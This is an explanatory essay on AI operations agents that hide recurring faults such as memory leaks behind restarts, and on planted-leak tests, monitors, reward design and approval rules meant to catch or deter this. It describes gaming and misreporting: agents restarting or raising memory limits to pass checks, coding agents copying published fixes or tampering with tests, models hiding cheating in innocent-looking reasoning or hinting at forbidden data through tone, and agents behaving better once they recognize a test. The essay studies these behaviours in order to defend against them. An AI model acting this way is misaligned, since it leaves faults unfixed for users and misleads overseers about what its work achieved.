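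Microsoft has run experiments like this on Azure's own machines. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a service called Narya that predicts when a machine is about to fail and chooses a response. It may move customers' virtual machines to other machines, reboot the host system while preserving them, or do nothing. In one mode, Narya picks the response at random and counts how often customers' virtual machines are interrupted over the next 10 to 30 days.

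Several details would carry over to operations agents. A machine that Narya flags twice gets the same response both times, because its condition on the two dates is probably related. The count of interruptions starts when Narya decides on a response, not when it acts, so interruptions that happen before a slow response begins count against it. Levy and colleagues count interruptions instead of minutes of downtime, partly because customers can find frequent short interruptions more annoying than a single longer one. Endless quick restarts would score badly on that measure.

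In nine production experiments, Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with fixed rules, while the best possible choices would have reduced them by 35%. Levy and colleagues also explain how a fixed rule can become outdated. Restarting may be the best response while most failures are temporary, but stop being the best as permanent faults become more common. A team that always restarts would never find this out, so Narya has a second mode that mostly uses the response that has worked best but keeps trying the others on 5% to 10% of machines. According to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, a later system that builds on Narya has cut reboots by over 36% further. These figures measure how much less customers were disrupted, not how many of the underlying faults anyone repaired.

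For an operations agent, a permanent comparison group of 5% would affect few users, but distinguishing 60% recurrence from 30% would take about 400 faults in total instead of 80. The harm to users depends on the fault. The example leak gives 12 hours' warning, so an agent that skips the restart and spends two hours on a fix causes about 14,400 slow requests. If a service has stopped answering and the fix takes 60 minutes instead of 3, about 342,000 more requests fail.

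A team can limit the harm by including only alerts that leave hours to respond and by letting any engineer step in. If an engineer does step in, the team should still count the fault in the group it started in, or the hard cases will drop out of the comparison. The result then applies only to faults that build up slowly, but restarts hide those faults best.

*Deoxys* (2024) presents another Microsoft system, which learns from past records which mitigations work and so avoids experimenting on customers. Past records are little help if everyone has always responded to a fault in the same way. For example, if every leak alert ended in a restart, the records contain no information about what diagnosing the leak would have achieved.

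### Planted leaks

Because a company seldom knows the true cause of every real incident, it can test the agent with a planted memory leak, whose cause it knows. The team adds the leak to a service with little traffic, waits for the alert, and checks whether the agent finds the leaking code or only clears the alert. The leak has to survive a restart, unlike the ITBench faults that STRATUS cleared by restarting pods. Clark and colleagues also plant correlated failures, in which several components fail from one shared cause, so an agent can't succeed by treating each one separately.

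Suppose the agent has been finding 90% of planted leaks. If that rate hasn't changed, it will find six or fewer out of ten only about 1.3% of the time, so the team can treat six or fewer as an alarm. If the agent's true rate has dropped to 50%, a test with ten planted leaks will trigger the alarm 83% of the time.

Waiting 36 hours for each alert is slow, but a leak that triggers the alert in two hours must be 18 times as fast, which makes it easier to find. The test must also record what the agent did, not just whether the service recovered. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known shortcuts into a test environment so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent took one. With a planted leak, the shortcut is to restart the service and close the incident, and the audit log alone shows whether the agent did this.

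An agent might recognize the test. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation, and an odd service name, unnaturally steady traffic or a suspicious recent edit can reveal that a leak was planted. Nobody seems to have measured whether operations agents investigate more carefully when they notice these signs. An agent that did so would pass the tests it recognized and still restart real services without looking for the cause of the fault.

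The team can make its tests harder for the agent to recognize by bringing back old bugs, undoing their fixes in an otherwise normal release. It can also compare the agent's work on planted leaks with its work on real leaks that engineers later confirmed. If the agent finds 90% of the planted leaks and 30% of the real ones, it may be recognizing the tests, though the planted leaks may also be easier to find.

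### Reviewing what the agent did

People or other models can also read the agent's records and look for shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes monitoring coding agents this way during training. The agents had to fix real software bugs, and their reward depended on whether the tests passed. Some found the published fix online instead of working out their own. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training would have reinforced this shortcut. Attempts that tampered with the test machinery passed only 41% of the time.

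The monitor compared each attempt's commands, network requests, version-control operations, opened and edited files and final patch with a list of suspicious patterns, and reduced the reward when one matched. At regular intervals throughout training, an AI reviewer read a sample of recent attempts, focusing on those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the researchers added any recurring new shortcuts to the list.

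| Average over three coding benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the monitor found a shortcut | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests with a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Most people would compare the totals in the last row, which adds up the two rows above it, and by that figure the monitored model is worse. The improvement appears only after separating honest passes from the rest. However, the monitor that set the penalty also decided which passes were honest, so a model that had learned a shortcut missing from the list would count as clean.

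For an operations agent, the list might include restarting a service twice in a week without recording a cause, restarting before taking a heap snapshot, or raising an alert threshold during an incident. The Qwen monitor judges one attempt at a time, which isn't enough to catch a hidden leak. Each of the 20 restarts looks reasonable on its own, so the reviewer has to see all the incidents that share a fault fingerprint.

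The resulting records are long. At the pace of the agents in SREGym, 30 incidents would produce roughly 600 to 800 read-only commands before the first repair in each. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models reviewing very long records can overlook material in the middle. It also cites evidence that published tests may overrate monitors because they use fairly short records and a narrow range of cheats. Model reviewers can also disagree widely, as Incident-Arena's four judges did.

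People should therefore check a sample, and Jarmak argues that the sample has to include ordinary cases that no model flagged. Suppose a model flags 15 of 300 incidents, and engineers also read 30 of the other 285 at random. If three of the 30 turn out to be masked faults, the model has probably missed about 28, almost twice as many as it flagged. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 6 to 75. A team that read only the flagged cases would have no estimate of how many the model missed.

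A reviewer can also look for shortcuts that failed. *HACKTRACE* (2026) trains its detector to recognize attempted shortcuts whether or not they worked, using 173,561 labelled coding sessions. An agent that tries a blind restart and investigates only after it fails has shown the same habit as one whose restart happened to work. The detector works from the agent's internal states, so a company that rents its agent from a vendor couldn't run it.

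### Comparing the agent with a trusted one

A list of patterns covers only known shortcuts. Another approach is to measure how far the agent's choices differ from those of an agent that people already trust. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, proposed this as a research problem after training simulated agents on flawed rewards. In one simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Small models let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other traffic moving fast and left the car's passengers stuck. In four of the nine reward designs, behaviour changed this abruptly as models grew, so results from smaller models gave little warning.

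The detector sees the trusted agent and a new one, but not the true reward. At regular points, it takes the situation the new agent is in and compares the probabilities that each agent gives to every possible action. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *M* is their average, one measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)

where KL(*P*‖*M*) is the sum of *P* × log₂(*P*/*M*) over all actions. The result is 0 for identical choices and 1 for choices that never overlap. If the trusted agent restarts a leaking pod half the time and investigates otherwise, and the new one restarts it 90% of the time, the distance is 0.15. The detector averages the distances over a run and flags the agent if the average is too high.

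Pan and colleagues tested three versions of a detector on five tasks, each with 10 to 23 trained agents. They measured how often the detector gave a bad agent a higher score than an acceptable one; guessing would give 50%. The version that used the averaged Jensen–Shannon distance scored 89% on one task and 45% on another. A version that used the range of a different distance scored 88% on the task where the first had done worst, but fell to 57% elsewhere. Every version scored below 60% on at least one task.

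One likely reason is that distance measures any difference, harmful or not. An agent that had become much better at finding leaks would also stand out. The choice of trusted agent matters too, because if an older version always restarted the pod, a new version that did the same would look fine. A company could still use the method to prompt a review by giving each incident's evidence to both agents and letting only one of them act.

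Later methods mostly compare what happens inside a model before and after training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that tracks the size of the numbers in the model's final layer, which drops sharply when reward hacking begins. *IR³* (2026) infers the reward that could have produced a change in a model's behaviour, and tests this method on models whose reward the researchers already knew. Both methods need the model's weights and a copy of the model from before the training, so the agent's maker can use them more easily than its customers can.

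### When the monitor becomes a target

If a company rewards its agent for any of these measures, such as a low restart share or a clean review, the measure becomes another proxy that the agent can game, as with MTTR. Pan and colleagues warned that agents would learn to get past a detector used in training. Jarmak summarizes a 2025 experiment at OpenAI by Baker and colleagues, in which one model read another's written reasoning for signs of cheating. This caught far more cheating than reading its actions alone. When the researchers put strong pressure on the agents in training to avoid being flagged by the monitor, the agents kept cheating, but their reasoning began to look innocent. Light pressure helped at first, but the experiment didn't establish how much was safe.

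The pressure can also come from outside training. Jarmak points out that if a team reruns an agent until the monitor gives no warnings, or keeps the prompts that produce the fewest warnings, the team is selecting for agents that the monitor misses.

*The Verification Horizon* is evidence to the contrary, since using its monitor as a penalty suppressed the visible shortcuts. *HACKTRACE* also reports that its detector stayed accurate when used as a penalty. Both results suggest that a monitor can withstand some training pressure, especially if people keep updating it. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts that neither monitor could recognize.

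*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a training record alone can't show whether a verifier has accepted wrong answers. The paper considers a verifier that accepts every correct answer, and compares a world where all the answers it accepts are correct with one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. Any alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both. For the same reason, no automatic correction that relies only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking the correct ones.

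In the running example, the verifier accepts a repair when the alert clears. If each record ends there, 20 restarts that fixed temporary glitches look identical to 20 that hid a leak. The proof assumes that nobody has other information about which answers are correct, but in practice engineers do. They know that a restart can't remove a bug from the code, and a longer record shows the alert coming back after a restart that hid a leak. The theorem is therefore a stronger reason to give monitors information that the verifier lacks than to give up on them.

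The most direct protection is to keep some measures out of both training and the choice of prompts. A company might use recurrence within three days to help choose an agent, and reserve planted leaks and recurrence within 30 days for checking. It can also rotate the measures, so that an agent has less time to adapt to each one. However, each new measure needs a new baseline, and an agent that trains through enough rotations will eventually have been exposed to them all.

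In an audit, someone who isn't responsible for the agent's performance figures checks a random sample of closed incidents to see whether the faults are really gone. Moya and colleagues show that auditing only some of the answers a verifier accepts can steer training towards fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, as long as the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward. They confirmed this in small simulated problems and with a language model. But audits used in training become part of the reward, so a company that uses them this way also needs a separate set whose results are never used in training.

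## Rewards and permissions that make masking less attractive

Once a company can tell that a fault has come back, it can penalize the agent for the recurrence. The calculations below use the example of the leaking pod from the earlier sections and are not results from trained agents.

### Charging for recurrences

Suppose the agent still loses one point for every minute an alert is open. It now also loses *c* points each time the same fault returns within 30 days of its action. If it restarts the pod, it loses 3 points for the alert and 20*c* afterwards, because the leak causes 20 more alerts in that time. If it spends 120 minutes fixing the leak, it loses 120 points and nothing more. Restarting loses its advantage when

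3 + 20*c* > 120

which means when *c* is above 117/20, or 5.85. A recurrence has to cost about as much as six minutes of open alert.

The charge has to be higher if repairs are slow or often fail. If a fix takes *D* minutes and works with probability *p*, a restart takes *m* minutes, and an unfixed fault returns *N* times in the window, then *c* has to exceed

(*D* − *m*) / (*pN*)

If an agent finds the leak half the time, the penalty must be above 11.7. Snowflake's *Troubleshoot Incidents Faster by Giving Your AI SRE Unified Telemetry* (2026) gives 370 minutes as its customers' baseline time for root-cause analysis of a complex incident. If a fix took that long and always worked, the penalty would have to be above 18.35.

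These figures assume that the company penalizes each action for every recurrence in its window. If it penalizes only the latest restart each time the leak returns, a restart brings one penalty instead of 20, and that penalty has to exceed 117.

An agent can easily game a short window by raising the pod's memory limit. The leak adds 10.5 GiB in seven days, so the agent can escape a 7-day window by raising the limit until the alert fires 10.5 GiB above the starting level. A limit of 16 GiB is enough if the alert stays at the same percentage of the limit, because it then fires at 13 GiB, eight days after a restart. The table assumes that the charge is 6 points and that raising the limit also takes 3 minutes.

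| What the agent does | Points lost, no charge | Points lost, 7-day window | Points lost, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts at every alert | 3 | 27 | 123 |
| Raises the limit to 16 GiB, then restarts at every alert | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Fixes the leak while the first alert is open | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Restarts, then fixes the leak before the next alert | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Even with the 30-day window, raising the limit remains attractive because the leak then returns only three times. The charge would have to exceed 39 points before fixing the leak during the alert scored better. A nightly restart is even harder to deter because it keeps memory below the alert level, so no recurrence is counted however long the window is. The company therefore has to count repeated restarts and limit increases as recurrences, whether or not an alert came first. A higher limit is sometimes the right repair,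 so the company could also allow it with a person's approval.

Some faults have no available fix, and penalizing the agent for them only adds noise to its reward. A person can end the penalty by recording that the company accepts the fault and will restart the service on a schedule, but the agent shouldn't be able to make that decision itself.

### Waiting before paying the reward

A training environment can hold back the reward until the repaired service has run under load for a while. Some benchmarks already check repairs more than once. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a hung server. Depending on the task, its evaluator checks the result immediately, runs a sustained workload to look for problems that appear later, restarts the service, or searches for leftovers from the incident.

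On InfraBench, agents passed 91.5% of the checks for a working service, 80.9% of those for a lasting repair and 38.9% of those for cleaning up. Not every task has all three kinds of check, so the figures come from different sets of tasks. They still suggest that a reward given as soon as the service works would often reward unfinished jobs. InfraBench's score is a weighted share of the checks passed. An agent trained on it would get some reward for a repair that didn't last, unless the lasting-repair checks had most of the weight.

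A check that restarts the service, like the one in Incident-Arena, can miss a slow leak because the restart empties the heap. The load test therefore has to run before this check, with no restarts during the test, and last long enough for the leak to show.

In the example, that means about 13 million requests, or 36 hours at normal traffic. Replaying traffic at ten times the normal rate would cut this to 3.6 hours, if the service can handle the load and the leak grows with requests rather than on a timer. Gao and colleagues plan tasks that replay the workload behind an incident, so that an agent can't pass by silencing the alert, but they have no results from these yet.

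Waiting after each repair makes training much slower. Suppose training requires 8,000 repair attempts, and a company runs 100 test clusters side by side. At five minutes an attempt, training takes under seven hours. With a 36-hour wait after each attempt, it takes about 120 days, and with a 3.6-hour wait, about 12. A company could reserve the long wait for faults that build up slowly, but it would have to know in advance which faults those are.

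A late reward is also harder to assign to the right action. By the time it arrives, the agent may have restarted the pod, changed two settings and patched the code, and the reward is a single number for all of these actions. In production, other people have usually changed something too. Daily releases, for example, restart the pods and keep the leak below the alert level, so the agent gets the full reward for a restart. Exempting one pod from the daily releases until the reward is due would prevent this.

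### Rewarding diagnosis separately

An agent can be rewarded for naming the right cause without waiting to see whether the fault returns. In a press release that Business News This Week carried in November 2026, Resolve AI announced SRE-1, a 27-billion-parameter model trained to find the root causes of production alerts. The company says that reinforcement learning alone raised the success rate of a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8%, on the same incidents with the same tools. The test ran each of 49 difficult production cases five times. A group of five SRE-1 investigations matched the strongest general model the company tried, at a lower cost.

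During training, the model's tools showed it only what was visible when the alert fired, which sensibly kept it from cheating by looking up the answer in a later patch. Rewarding diagnosis is much more practical than using a reward delayed by 36 hours, which could arrive only four times in succession during the final training run of 7.4 days.

All these figures come from the company. The announcement doesn't explain how the company scored answers during training. At 38.8%, most single investigations of hard cases still failed. The company also reports root-cause accuracy of "up to 95%" for its complete product, but that is a best case on a different mix of alerts.

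A model can also score well on diagnosis with little investigation. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Jev, a tool that answers a question by choosing from a list of options. A program collected evidence from the cluster and offered possible causes, Jev picked one along with the observations that supported it, and the program assembled these into a report. The system used no language-model agent, yet 80 of its 105 diagnoses passed, across 21 faults from the SREGym-Lite benchmark. The median time was 14.6 seconds.

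This experiment was honest, but it shows how far an agent could get by learning which causes are common and which observations go with them. That knowledge is useful for narrowing down causes quickly, but to earn a reward for the example leak, an agent should have to name the code that holds on to the memory and produce heap evidence for it.

The reward also has to be given only once per fault. Otherwise, an agent that correctly reports the same leak at each of 20 alerts earns 20 rewards and has a reason not to repair it. One defence is to reward the agent only when it both names the cause and repairs it. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that the on-call agent their company sells did both on every problem in their own run of the SREGym benchmark. If that result holds up, SREGym is no longer useful for comparing the best agents, and training on it would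 teach them little.

### Approving each step in advance

An overseer can also estimate the cost of recurrences before they happen. When the agent proposes a restart, the overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges what it will lead to and sets the reward on the spot. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits an action only with

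immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training then gives the agent no reason to pursue a long plan that the overseer wouldn't understand or endorse.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured reward rose, while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better, although both versions got the same feedback at each step. An operations agent that writes the health check for its own repair could similarly write one that is too easy to pass.

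Whether MONA helps with the leak depends on what the company rewards. If each resolved incident earns one point, masking the leak with a restart earns a point now and more later, because the leak remains and causes more incidents to resolve. MONA gives the agent no credit for those later points. A restart and a fix then earn one point each, so even slight approval for the fix makes it the better choice for the agent.

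With a penalty on open minutes, masking takes a single step. A restart loses 3 points and a fix loses 120, however far ahead the agent looks. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't prevent single-step reward hacks, so preventing masking depends on the overseer's approval, which would have to favour the fix by more than 117 points. An overseer who expects 20 recurrences would have to count each as a loss of more than 5.85 points. One who thinks there is only an even chance of a leak would have to count each as a loss of more than 11.7. Approval then works like the recurrence charge, but it is given in advance, which avoids the 36-hour wait, and it applies to one particular action.

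The approval must not depend on what happens later. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would raise the reward. When they based approval for a summary on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from it, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy picked up the hints. A count of recurrences is also an observed outcome, so a company that trains on it loses part of MONA's protection.

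For leaks, this seems a reasonable tradeoff, because recurrences are easy to count and engineers understand the agent's shortcut. Farquhar and colleagues themselves consider MONA probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend more monitoring first. MONA's advance approval is more attractive for leaks that take weeks to return, but it would have to cover the whole process. If a team trains its agent this way and then keeps the prompts with the lowest monthly MTTR, it brings back the long-term incentive that MONA removed.

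### Problem records, evidence and restart caps

Most companies buy their agents and can't change the training, but they can decide what counts as a finished job and what the agents may do without asking.

IT departments have long kept separate records for incidents, which are interruptions to a service, and problems, which are their causes. With separate records, the agent may close the alert after three minutes, but the problem record stays open until someone other than the agent has verified the cause and the repair. For the leak, verification could mean that a pod runs the new code for 72 hours, twice the usual interval between restarts, without a steady rise in memory. Each new alert from the same fault is added to the existing record, so after a month the team has one open problem record that lists 20 restarts.

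The record should include the agent's reasoning at each restart. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google requires its agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for an action and their confidence. An investigator can later see whether the agent listed a leak as a hypothesis at the third alert and restarted the pod anyway.

Resolve AI says its on-call product already links related alerts to an underlying problem and watches each fix until the recovery holds. The announcement doesn't give the length of the watch, which matters because a restart would pass as a fix if the watch were shorter than 36 hours.

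Open records can pile up. Snowflake reports that only 30% of root-cause analyses are completed, and a company with hundreds of old problems may stop looking at the list. Ranking problems by the number of bad requests they cause would help. The example leak causes 1,764,000 bad requests a month, so it would probably rank high. Verified records are also better training material than tickets that end when the alert clears, because the model retrained in Countdown-Code hardly cheated once its examples were clean.

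A second rule protects the evidence in the heap. The agent can save a heap snapshot before it restarts a pod, or it can take the pod out of service and leave it running. To isolate a pod this way in Kubernetes, the agent changes the label that connects the pod to its service. Traffic stops going to the pod, and Kubernetes starts a replacement. A leak that grows with requests then stops growing, and engineers can examine the isolated pod in the morning. Until then, the pod ties up about 3.25 GiB of memory. Kubernetes also keeps running the liveness probe on it, so the team has to configure the probe beforehand to tolerate the pause while the program writes a snapshot.

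Isolating one pod per fault is enough, since leaked objects already fill most of its memory by the time the agent restarts it. The team can build the isolation step into the restart command so that the agent can't skip it.

The third rule limits how many times the agent may restart a service for the same fault before it has to call an engineer. With a cap of two, the third alert from the example leak goes to an engineer four and a half days after the first process started. The count should run for as long as the problem record is open, because a weekly count would miss a leak that returns every five days and so never causes more than two restarts in any seven. It should also include scheduled restarts and limit increases.

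A cap shouldn't leave the service to crash. The example alert comes 12 hours before the pod reaches its memory limit, so the agent can call an engineer immediately and restart the pod anyway if nobody has responded after ten hours. The cap mainly affects people, by restoring some of the annoyance with recurring alerts that Palcuie fears agents will remove.

Google also assesses the risk of each action its agents propose, considering the error budget, active incidents, current deployments and the time of day. Restarting one pod at night would probably look safe every time. The assessment would discourage masking only if it also considered how many times the agent had already restarted the service for the same fault.

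### Why the no-regression rule doesn't stop masking

STRATUS has a safety rule that sounds as if it should rule out bad repairs. Chen and colleagues call it transactional no-regression, and it requires that an agent never leaves the system in a worse state than it found it. They measure the severity of a state *s* as

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × violated service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy nodes

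with positive weights, and set it to infinity if the whole system is down. The agent records the current state, then runs a plan of at most 20 commands while no other agent may change anything. If severity afterwards is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, a separate agent undoes them. In one of the researchers' examples, a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 30, so the undo agent restores the earlier state at 15.

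The rule makes repeated attempts much safer, because a failed repair often damages the system further and leaves more to fix on the next attempt. On the 13 mitigation problems in AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved 69.2% with the rule, 23.1% with retries but no undo, and 15.4% with a single attempt.

Suppose that when the leak alert fires, it is the only open alert, nothing else is wrong, and each weight is 1, so severity is 1. The agent restarts the pod, severity falls to 0, and the rule keeps the change. Thirty-six hours later severity is 1 again, and another restart brings it back to 0. Severity never rises above its starting value during the month, so the agent obeys the rule throughout. A real fix also brings severity to 0, so the formula doesn't favor it over a restart. A restart does improve the system by this measure, and in most ways it does so for users too.

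Adding a term for open problem records to the severity measure would help a little. The rule would still accept the restart, because restarting would lower severity, but severity wouldn't reach zero until someone had verified the repair. The agent would also need an instruction to keep working until severity reached zero.

The undo requirement has a gap that matters more for leaks. STRATUS allows only actions that it can reverse, and Chen and colleagues include deleting a pod in their example of the undo list. Undoing the deletion recreates the pod from its recorded description, but not the contents of its heap. They acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult for state inside an application. STRATUS already moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, and isolating a pod before restarting the service would similarly preserve its memory.

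### Whether users have to wait longer

Any of these measures could make users wait longer. An agent that expects a heavy penalty for recurrences may spend two hours hunting for a bug when a restart would have ended the outage in three minutes. This worry is realistic, because Rachleff and colleagues say that until the past year, agents tended to attempt large code changes where a rollback or extra capacity would have been enough.

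The company can make masking less attractive by scoring the agent separately on relieving users and fixing the fault. The agent loses one point for each minute that users suffer harm, until a restart relieves them, and, say, 4 points for each day that the problem record stays open. If it restarts at the first alert and never fixes the leak, over 30 days it loses 3 points for harm to users and 120 for the open record, or 123 in total, even before counting later alerts. If it fixes the leak while the first alert is open, it loses 120 points for harm to users and 4 for the open record, or 124. If it restarts first and then fixes the leak within a day, it loses only 3 + 4, or 7, so it scores best by helping users first and then fixing the leak.

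Penalizing an agent for each day a problem stays open is safer than rewarding it for each durable fix, because an agent that also writes code could earn rewards by fixing bugs it had introduced itself. An agent could still avoid the daily penalty by closing the record before the problem is fixed, so someone outside its control needs to check the decision to close, as with any monitor that becomes part of the reward.

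Separate scores work only if the agent keeps working after the alert clears. A July 2026 post by Resolve AI describes on-call work as two jobs, handling alerts and making the next shift quieter, and says the second never happens in a busy week. In VentureBeat's *Resolve AI says the AI coding boom is breaking production systems*, the company's chief executive, Spiros Xanthos, says its agents can now run in the background at all times. Between alerts, an agent could work on open problem records if its owners pay for the computing time and give it access to the code.

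Saving evidence can still delay relief in one case, when a service runs as a single pod and there is no room for a second. The agent then has to write the snapshot before it restarts the pod. This takes about 35 seconds for the example pod, and about 3,500 requests fail in that time. In each further cycle of the leak, 88,200 requests are slow or fail, so the snapshot is worth taking if it brings the repair forward by even one cycle.
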